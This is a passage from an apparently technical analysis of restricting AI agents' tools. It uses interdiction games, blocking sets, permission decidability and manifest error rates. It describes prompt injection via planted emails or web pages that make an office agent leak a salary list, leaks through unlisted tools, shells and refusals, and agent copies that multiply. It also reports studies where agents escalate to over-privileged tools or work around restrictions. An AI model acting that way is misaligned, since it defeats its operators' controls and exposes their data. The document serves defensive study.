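An attacker may also not adapt to restrictions at all. Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan (2009), in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, give the example of bank robbers who flee without knowing where the roadblocks are. Their evader moves through a network with fixed probabilities and never looks for a way around the blocks. Each block has some chance of catching an evader who runs into it. An attack through a planted email that names send_mail is similar if the agent fails when that tool is missing instead of trying another.

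Removing send_mail then stops every evader who was going to use it, even if the substitute post_web still works. Each further block adds less than it would have if made earlier, because earlier blocks already catch some of the same evaders. Choosing blocks greedily therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible chance of capture. *Evader Interdiction and Collateral Damage* (2011) proves that this factor is the best possible. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, even with two evaders.

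The 63% guarantee depends on the evader not reacting. If the evader picks a new path after each block, the proof no longer works.

Planning for the wrong kind of evader can do worse than wasting a block. Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues (2010), in *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader*, describe a network with four paths that cost the evader 9, 8, 8 and 8.01. The first three share a final edge. The defender can remove one edge and wants the evader's cost to be as high as possible:

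| Edge removed | Cost to an evader who finds the cheapest path | Average cost to an evader who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8.25 |
| The shared edge | 8.01 | 8.01 |
| An edge used by only one path of cost 8 | 8 | 8.34 |

Removing the shared edge is the best choice against a perfect evader. But it is worse than doing nothing against one that chooses its path at random, because it closes the high-cost path along with the two low-cost ones.

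Deciding which model is right requires data. In their 2009 paper, Gutfraind and colleagues wrote that they knew of little evidence about how accurate either model was in applications.

### Near-optimal choices and hidden goals

Quantal response requires an estimate of how often the agent makes each mistake. A defender who lacks one can assume only that the mistakes are small. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any action worth less than δ below its best, and prepare the leader for whichever of these hurts most. In the notation of plan interdiction, the defender solves

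max over S ⊆ M of [ min over π of V(S; π) − c(S) ]

where the minimum covers every plan π within δ of the attacker's best. In the earlier example with plans worth 10, 8 and 3 to the agent, raising δ from 1 to 3 raises the harm to prepare for from 5 to 50 if nothing is blocked.

The harm can jump like this when restrictions are fixed. Gan and colleagues show that if the leader can randomise, then under a mild condition its loss shrinks in proportion to δ once δ is small. However, finding the leader's best random strategy is easy only if the follower always chooses best. For any fixed δ above zero, it is NP-hard even to approximate that strategy to high accuracy.

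Randomised restrictions have their own weakness when they leave the agent indifferent between harmful and harmless strategies. Suppose a stranger gains 4 from a false invoice that nobody checks and loses 1 if someone does. If the company checks a share p of payments, an attempt is worth 4 − 5p on average, which is zero at p = 80%. Under optimistic tie-breaking, an indifferent stranger doesn't try, so checking exactly 80% is enough. But if the stranger does try, one attempt in five would succeed.

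Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all games the leader has a unique best commitment. If that commitment is fixed, the follower has only one best reply. If it is randomised, the follower has another reply that is just as good for itself but worse for the leader. The company can break this tie by checking 85% of payments, so that an attempt loses the stranger 0.25 on average. That deters a stranger who always chooses best, but not one who overestimates the value of an attempt by more than 0.25. A fixed restriction avoids the problem with ties, but it does not protect against a follower who makes larger mistakes.

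An attacker can also choose moves that look poor in order to mislead the defender. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that hides its destination. An observer watches the start of the path, estimates the probability of each possible goal, and then removes or lengthens links to delay the planner as much as possible. Older methods had the planner head for a decoy or make several goals look equally likely. The new method picks early moves that give the observer little help in deciding which links to change. In simulated grid worlds, when the observer intervened while the goal was still unclear, this planner reached its goal by a shorter path than one that had prepared for the worst possible intervention.

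A company that studies an agent's logs before deciding what to remove is in the observer's position. The deception depends on the observer having to guess the agent's goal, so it doesn't work against restrictions that block the strategies for every goal the company is worried about.

### How current AI agents choose

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents choose between narrow and broad tools. Each of their 544 simulated tasks offers six tools, any of which can do the job alone. Three have narrow privileges, and three have broader ones, such as an administrator override. The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call works. The agent has five turns. Its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

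Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which started with a broad tool in only 5 tasks but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

This pattern doesn't fit an agent with fixed preferences, even an imprecise one. In a follow-up with the same tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B picked a broad tool first in 5.9% of them. If it had the same chance at each of the five turns, it would use a broad tool at some point in about 26% of tasks. It did so in 87.7%. Without the failures, the figure was 6.1%. Quantal response can still describe such an agent, but the values in the formula have to depend on what has happened so far. (Changing course after an error isn't irrational in itself, since the error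 is evidence that the tool may not work.)

The result matters for where a defender places a restriction. If the bank enforces the rule, the agent learns of it through a failed call, which might push the agent towards a broader tool, as a temporary error does. The benchmark did not test this, because its errors had nothing to do with permissions. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions found that Claude usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

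General safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score on a standard benchmark from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better. It rewarded agents for finishing with narrow tools and penalised early use of broad ones, which reduced the rate of over-privileged choices for Qwen3-8B to 27%. Instructing agents to use the least privilege also helped, but less once tools had started to fail.

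The follow-up, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, examined whether agents choose badly because they can't see how powerful each tool is. The experimenters added a note to every tool description with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Eight models did the tasks with the notes, with an instruction to prefer low privilege, with both, and with neither. The results for Qwen3.5-397B were:

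| What the agent received | Broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Broad tool at any point | Task done with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes halved early escalation, but mostly by delaying it. In one task, the agent without notes tried one narrow tool and then a broad one. With the notes, the agent tried all three narrow tools before using the same broad tool. With both the notes and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, and the retry worked.

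Information unrelated to privilege could also change an agent's choices. Notes about typical response times raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early escalation from 18.6% to 30.7%, partly because it was more likely to call a tool at all. Models also handled failure differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It rarely used a broad tool but completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that did not exist.

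An agent's training can affect how it reacts to restrictions even when its goal stays the same. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt analysed agents trained by reward when a supervisor could replace their chosen actions. Some common training algorithms produced agents that ignored the replacements, while others produced agents that tried to avoid any that would lower their reward. The analysis predates today's tool-using agents, but it is a good reason not to infer an agent's response from its reward alone.

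### When it is safe to assume a perfect adversary

If an agent's goal is to do as much harm as possible, choosing badly cannot make it more dangerous. Let h(p) be the harm that plan p does. After the restrictions, a perfect adversary does harm equal to the largest h(p) among the remaining plans, and no agent can do more. A defender who minimises this maximum therefore has a limit on harm that holds whatever mistakes the agent makes.

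The guarantee also holds if the agent merely ranks the plans in the same order as the harm they do. In *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, Balachander (2020) found a similar divide in games of unlimited length. If one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader's strategy still works when the follower's replies are slightly poor or the payoffs are slightly wrong, but in other games optimal strategies are fragile.

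The reply fails when the assumed agent perfectly pursues a goal other than causing the most harm. A perfect agent trying to finish its task may choose a plan that does little harm, while a clumsier agent may choose one that does far more. Only a perfect planner that seeks the most harm gives an upper limit on the harm, but defenders can easily confuse the two assumptions because both involve a flawless planner.

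Even a valid limit can be a poor basis for choosing restrictions. Suppose the only danger is that the office agent attaches the wrong file to one message in 10,000, and that each such leak loses the company 200 hours of work. At 100 messages a week, the expected loss is 2 hours a week. A defender who plans for a perfect adversary would remove both send_mail and post_web, or give up read_files, and lose at least 6 hours a week. In the network with four paths, the worst-case choice guarantees that no evader can get through for less than 8.01. But it improves the guarantee by only 0.01, and it makes things easier for an evader who picks a path at random.

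Behavioural models can avoid this waste, but their estimates may not carry over from one setting to another. Yang and colleagues measured an over-privilege rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same tasks, though they ordered the tools and ran the model differently. Companies also replace their models often. An attacker can search for inputs that make a normally cautious agent choose badly, so a low average rate of harmful choices is weak protection against someone who can try many times.

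It makes sense for the company to assume the worst case for harms it can't accept, and to use behavioural estimates to divide the remaining restrictions among harms it can accept. Where the estimates are uncertain, the company can compute the best restrictions under several models of the agent. If every model leads to the same restrictions, it doesn't need to know which model is right. If the results differ, it can test the agent under each set of restrictions before choosing one.

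## When the list of tools or harmful strategies is wrong

A complete blocking set works whatever the agent chooses, but only against the harmful strategies the defender has listed. If the defender missed a strategy, or a tool can do more than the defender thinks, the guarantee does not apply to the real system.

### An eighth tool

Suppose the office agent also has edit_shared_doc, which writes in a document that the company has shared with its accountants through a public link. Nobody listed this tool as a way out, because the staff think of it as editing rather than sending. It adds two harmful strategies, with supports {fetch_web, read_files, edit_shared_doc} and {read_mail, read_files, edit_shared_doc}. Three of the six minimal blocking sets fail as a result:

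| Removed tools | Lost work | Blocks the two new strategies? |
|---|---|---|
| send_mail, post_web, run_code, pay_invoice | 12 | neither |
| read_files, run_code, pay_invoice | 13 | both |
| read_mail, fetch_web | 18 | both |
| fetch_web, send_mail, run_code, pay_invoice | 19 | only the one that starts with a web page |
| read_mail, send_mail, post_web, run_code | 20 | only the one that starts with an email |
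| read_mail, read_files, run_code | 21 | both |

The lowest-cost set does worst. A stranger can use an email to make the agent copy the salary list into the document, and can then read the list by opening the link. The two-tool set still blocks this attack because the stranger's instructions never reach the agent.

The defender cannot remove a tool that nobody has listed, so a blocking set has to stop the strategies that use it by removing something else they need. For example, closing the sources of untrusted text still works when there is an unlisted exit, but closing only the listed exits does not.

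The same reasoning applies to a source that nobody listed, which weakens the apparent case for cutting sources. If a colleague saved a supplier's attachment to the company's disk, read_files returns text that an outsider wrote. The agent can then follow instructions in the attachment and email out the salary list, even without read_mail and fetch_web. Removing those two tools also doesn't stop an agent that leaks data for its own reasons or attaches the wrong file. Removing read_files prevents these leaks, but it doesn't stop a harmful program or a false invoice.

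The defender can avoid the simplest version of this mistake by enforcing a list of permitted tools instead of a list of removed ones, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The agent then can't use edit_shared_doc until somebody adds it to the list, and that person may notice what it does.

Choosing the fewest restrictions only works if the list of tools stays up to date. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, inventoried one coding agent's tools from the inside and found that only 30% were visible at the start of a session, though the agent could load the rest later. Takashita distinguishes the connections a defender sees at one moment from those that exist at any time during a period. If a dangerous connection is open in one of T equal phases, a defender who watches w consecutive phases, starting at random, sees it with probability w/T. If the agent decides when to load a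 tool, it can wait until the defender stops watching, so the defender has to work out everything the agent could load.

### Tools that can imitate other tools

A list of permitted tools is also misleading if one of them can do the work of many others. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) contrasts a shell, which lets an agent run arbitrary code, with a catalogue that offers only the functions the deployer has authorised. The office agent's run_code is like a shell. If the machine has a network connection and stored passwords, a program it runs can read files, download web pages and send mail.

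Whenever run_code can do the work of another tool, every support that contains that tool has a version with run_code in its place. For a leak that the agent starts itself, the support {read_files, send_mail} shrinks to {run_code}. Removing run_code is the only way to hit that support, so every blocking set must contain run_code.

Removing the two-tool set, read_mail and fetch_web, also fails if run_code has a network connection. An agent that reconciles accounts might still write a program to download exchange rates from a web page. Instructions planted on that page would reach the agent through the program's output, and the agent could carry them out with another program.

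Takashita considered ten kinds of effect that the coding agent could have. With every tool named for an effect removed, the agent could still cause five of the ten through the shell. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), three widely used coding agents protect files in different ways: Gemini's file tool checks paths in its own code, Codex uses a sandbox in the operating system, and Claude asks for approval. The shell bypasses all three because the protection applies to particular tools rather than to the whole process. *CAGE* (2026) cites a stress test of Claude Code's automatic permission checks that found a similar gap. The agent could make the same change through a tool that the checks did not evaluate.

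Searching for forbidden words is a poor substitute. Takashita planted eight holes in a trading application. The existing list of forbidden strings caught two of them, while a program that traced which functions could call which others caught all eight. (Takashita both planted the holes and built the second check, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.)

The defender can remove run_code or confine it to a sandbox without a network connection or passwords. *Is Bash All You Need?* also tests an intermediate option, in which the model writes a Python program that can loop over and combine the catalogue's functions but runs in an environment with no shell and no other way to act. Such a program can do only what the listed tools can do, provided that the environment has no security holes.

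### Whether a right can ever leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every system, what an agent could eventually reach, even if a defender gives the program a complete description of the system.

They represent permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, a file's owner can give another subject the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it just before.

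The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape, out of permissions:

- Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next square.
- A symbol on a square is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another right of this kind, held by the subject whose square the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine is a command that replaces a few rights. When the machine passes the end of the tape used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

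A permission system can simulate a Turing machine, using one right to represent the machine's final state. That right leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide for every permission system whether a right can leak.

An agent that starts other agents, issues access tokens or shares documents is also changing a table of permissions. Whether the defender can analyse the changes depends on the rules:

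| Rules for changing permissions | Can an algorithm decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| Any commands of the kind above | no |
| No command creates subjects or objects | yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Each command makes only one change | yes, but deciding that a right can leak is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |
| The Graham-Denning scheme, a fixed set of rules for owners who hand out rights | yes, in time that grows with the cube of the input's size |

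The last row comes from *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, where Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that the question is undecidable whenever owners control access. For the row above it, Harrison and colleagues assumed in their proof that deletions never matter. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2006) showed that deletions can matter, because under the 1976 definition a right also leaks if a command deletes it from a cell and a later command puts it back. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the main undecidability theorem stands.

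The theorem rules out a single method that can decide safety for every system, but as Harrison and colleagues stressed, someone may still prove that a particular system is safe. A company can make such a proof easier by fixing the set of agents and accounts and not letting agents grant rights. The office then falls in the second row at worst, the same class as planning with no limit on plan length.

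In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) derive a similar result for agents that can run code. Their agent runs a program and, if that program finishes, runs a harmful one. Predicting the harm therefore requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. With limits on the agent's context, values and running time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

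Under the theorem's definition, a run is unsafe as soon as the agent requests a harmful program, even if the program is in a sandbox where it can't reach anything. So the theorem is a strong argument against filters that try to recognise harmful programs, but a much weaker one against withholding the network connection and passwords, which doesn't require the defender to predict what the program will do.

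### How errors add up across many tools

Even in a simple system, somebody has to judge what each tool can read and where its output may go. Karunanithi's study of tool manifests, which record these judgements, shows that small error rates quickly become a problem.

The chance of an open path given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^M, follows because M independent decisions, each wrong with probability p, are all right with probability (1 − p)^M. Karunanithi generated 2,000 catalogues of each size, with about 30% of the tools as confidential sources and p = 8%, and the results matched the formula:

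| Tools | Confidential sources | Attacks blocked | Catalogues with an open path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 100 | 30 | 92% | 91% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

The enforcement software, ChainCaps, did not catch these errors. It lets permissions only shrink as data passes from tool to tool, but the intermediate tools in these tests passed permissions on unchanged, so a budget that was too broad at the source stayed too broad. A second system, OpenAPPA, made the same decision as ChainCaps on all 488,400 test paths that Karunanithi ran through both.

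To keep the chance of an open path at 5%, the defender needs an error rate of roughly 5% divided by M, the number of independent decisions. For 60 decisions, that means fewer than one error in a thousand.

Because real errors are correlated, M should count independent decisions rather than sources. With 60 sources and p still at 8%:

| Sources covered by each decision | Independent decisions | Chance of an open path |
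|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99% |
| 5 | 12 | 63% |
| 20 | 3 | 22% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |

The average number of wrong sources is 4.8 in every row, so shared decisions concentrate the errors in fewer catalogues. At the correlation Karunanithi estimated, the chance that a catalogue has an open path falls from 99% to about 35%, but a catalogue that has one would contain 13.7 wrong sources on average.

Errors also clustered in the test on 114 real tools. Nine of the 15 models left a path open, whereas independent errors at the same rate would have left one in practically every catalogue. Six models still left a path open when they had a written policy to follow. Two small models made 155 of the 175 errors that gave data access to the network. Three frontier models made one such error in 279 decisions, but it left a path open in a catalogue that blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

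The tests can also miss a route for data to leave. In one set of simulated 200-tool catalogues, Karunanithi found an open path in 30% of them when testing only the web, and in 99% when also testing email and files. Similarly, a company that tests only send_mail and post_web would miss that data could leave through the shared document.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Even a complete list for one agent can miss a harmful strategy, because another agent may have a tool that the first one lacks. Spera proved that this can happen, and *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such cases.

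Parisel draws a graph of agents in which an arrow can lead from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages allow arrows in both directions, because even the reply to a delegated task can contain planted instructions. An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows.

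Suppose the office agent has lost send_mail and post_web but leaves notes for a newsletter agent that mails customers. The office agent can still send mail through the newsletter agent, so a planted email can again cause a leak. The defender has to compute the blocking set from both agents' combined tools, or cut the link between the agents.

Agents that approve other agents' access need a separate check. Parisel's method flags cases where an approving agent may influence the agent it gives access to, and cases where an agent requesting access may supply the evidence the approver relies on. In the second case, an agent without pay_invoice could still cause a false payment by writing a misleading report for the agent that approves payments.

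The method can miss links because it keeps an arrow between two agents only if their actions are far enough apart in the company's hierarchy, weighted by how sensitive the resources are. In Parisel's worked example, one agent reads another's decisions from a shared queue, but the graph omits this link because their resources are too close together. To find every route for a leak, a defender should set the distance threshold to zero. The graph may then connect nearly all the agents, although Parisel notes that an arrow doesn't prove that data ever flows along it.

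The number of agents may also grow. Takashita considers an agent that can start copies of itself with the same tools. If each agent makes b requests to start a copy and an approver grants a share a of them, each agent starts ab copies on average. If each agent makes five requests, the number of agents can grow without limit once the approver grants more than one in five. Above this threshold, the defender needs a fixed limit on the total number of agents.

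### Refusals that leak information

A restriction can itself create a way to leak information. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes attacks in which an agent tries a forbidden action, learns something from the refusal and passes it on through a permitted action. Suppose a stranger gets the office agent to look for a file about a merger with a particular company. The system refuses to open the file, but the refusal shows that the file exists. The agent mentions this in an email, and the stranger learns about the merger even though the agent never read the file.

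Software that tracks data misses what an agent learns from a refused call, because the call returns no data. Each refusal may reveal only one yes-or-no fact, but a long series of attempts can map out what the company is protecting. This is an example of what the computer scientist Butler Lampson called the confinement problem in 1973, in which a confined program can leak information through channels that the defender did not list.

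Chinaei's defence records every refusal as an event and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It guesses from timing because nobody can reliably trace the influence inside the model, and it may flag harmless calls. In a test, the defence stopped all three attacks, including one of this kind, while a simpler tracker stopped none. Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

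A refusal reveals a secret only if the decision to refuse depends on the secret. If the company removes read_files altogether, the agent gets the same result whether or not there is a merger file. Conditional rules preserve more useful work, but they create more refusals that reveal secrets. Giving the same answer for a forbidden file and a missing one prevents some of these leaks.

### Learning from the agent's behaviour

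An incomplete list can be extended as the agent reveals what it can do. Borrero, Prokopyev and Sauré, in *Sequential Interdiction with Incomplete Information and Learning*, study a leader who plays the same interdiction game many times but at first knows only some of the follower's activities. The leader discovers each of the others when the follower first uses it.

In each round, their policy chooses the restrictions that would hurt the follower most if the known activities were the only ones. Where the leader is unsure what an activity costs the follower, the policy assumes the highest possible cost. The resulting prediction can only overestimate how much the restrictions will hurt, because the real follower may have more options or lower costs. Two things can happen:

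- The follower does as badly as predicted. No other restrictions could do better, and the leader knows it.
- The follower does better than predicted. It has then used an unknown activity or one that costs less than the leader assumed, and the leader updates the list.

If the leader can observe the cost of each activity the follower uses, the leader's restrictions become as good as a fully informed leader's after at most as many rounds as there are activities. No policy has a better worst-case guarantee.

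For the office, this means the list would need few corrections. But each correction may require a real leak first, so the method is better suited to stopping repeated smuggling than to protecting a salary list, which can leak only once. The company also has to notice the leak, and it may not be monitoring an exit that is missing from the list. It therefore makes sense to do the learning in a test environment with false data, where the agent can act as a strategy finder without causing harm.

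A follower who knows that the leader is learning can exploit this. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) studies a network version of the game from the evader's side. The interdictor always blocks the most important links it has seen so far, while the evader plans several rounds ahead. Finding the evader's best plan is NP-hard even with two rounds, but a heuristic consistently did better than taking the shortest open path each time, including when the interdictor's observations were noisy. By analogy, a patient attacker might use send_mail for minor leaks and save the shared document for leaking the most important file.

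### Preparing for unlisted tools

A robust model includes the possibility of error from the start. Suppose the office may have one source of untrusted text, s, and one exit, e, that nobody listed, so the agent will keep both. The possible harmful strategies now include:

- {s, read_files, e}, where the defender can remove only read_files
- {s, run_code}, where the defender can remove only run_code
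- {s, pay_invoice}, where the defender can remove only pay_invoice

Any blocking set therefore has to remove all three tools, and removing them also blocks the original strategies. This loses 13 hours of work a week, only one more than the failed set with the smallest loss. The analysis still assumes that the list of tools that read private files is complete. If that list may also be missing a tool, a leak could use only unlisted tools, and no blocking set exists.

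The defender can also weigh the risk by its probability. If a leak would lose the company 200 hours of work, the extra hour a week is worthwhile once the weekly chance of a leak through an unlisted exit exceeds 0.5%.

The calculation becomes difficult when many facts are uncertain. Vorobeychik and Pritchard wrote in 2018 that the methods then available could not feasibly solve even small plan interdiction problems when the attacker's capabilities were uncertain. Their newer approach treats the uncertain facts as part of the starting state. If the attacker's value is a weighted sum of the facts, or close to one, an integer programming solver can choose the restrictions. The approach still covers only facts that the defender has thought of and given a probability.

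### Blocking each strategy twice

The defender can leave a margin for error by requiring at least two removals from each support:

|B ∩ Sᵢ| ≥ 2 for every i.

Removing two tools from each harmful strategy blocks it even if an unlisted tool can replace one of them. In general, removing r + 1 tools from each strategy protects against r replacements. The earlier algorithms need little change. For example, the greedy method keeps counting a strategy until it has lost two tools.

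Doing this for every strategy would remove most of the office agent's value. Three of the original supports have only two tools each, so the defender would have to remove read_mail, fetch_web, run_code and pay_invoice for those alone. Hitting the leaks twice would also require removing at least send_mail and post_web, which brings the loss to 30 of the 37 hours and leaves only read_files from the original list.

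Blocking the leaks twice and the other strategies once loses fewer hours. The smallest loss is 19 hours, from removing read_files, send_mail, post_web, run_code and pay_invoice. The agent can still read mail and web pages. Removing these five tools blocks leaks through the shared document. It also works if an unlisted search tool turns out to return text from private files, whereas the 13-hour set would fail. It fails if both the search tool and the shared document are available.

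Blocking a strategy with two removals helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each fails 5% of the time independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time. But if the agent still has a network connection and a general-purpose tool such as run_code, the removals of read_files and send_mail can both fail at once, because the agent can write code to read files and send mail.

The same applies to people who check the list. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 8% of confidential sources, and the company always adopts the stricter judgement. If their errors are independent, both misjudge a given source 0.64% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 60 sources leaves an open path falls from 99% with one reviewer to 32% with two. If both reviewers are copies of the same model, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second review will help much less.
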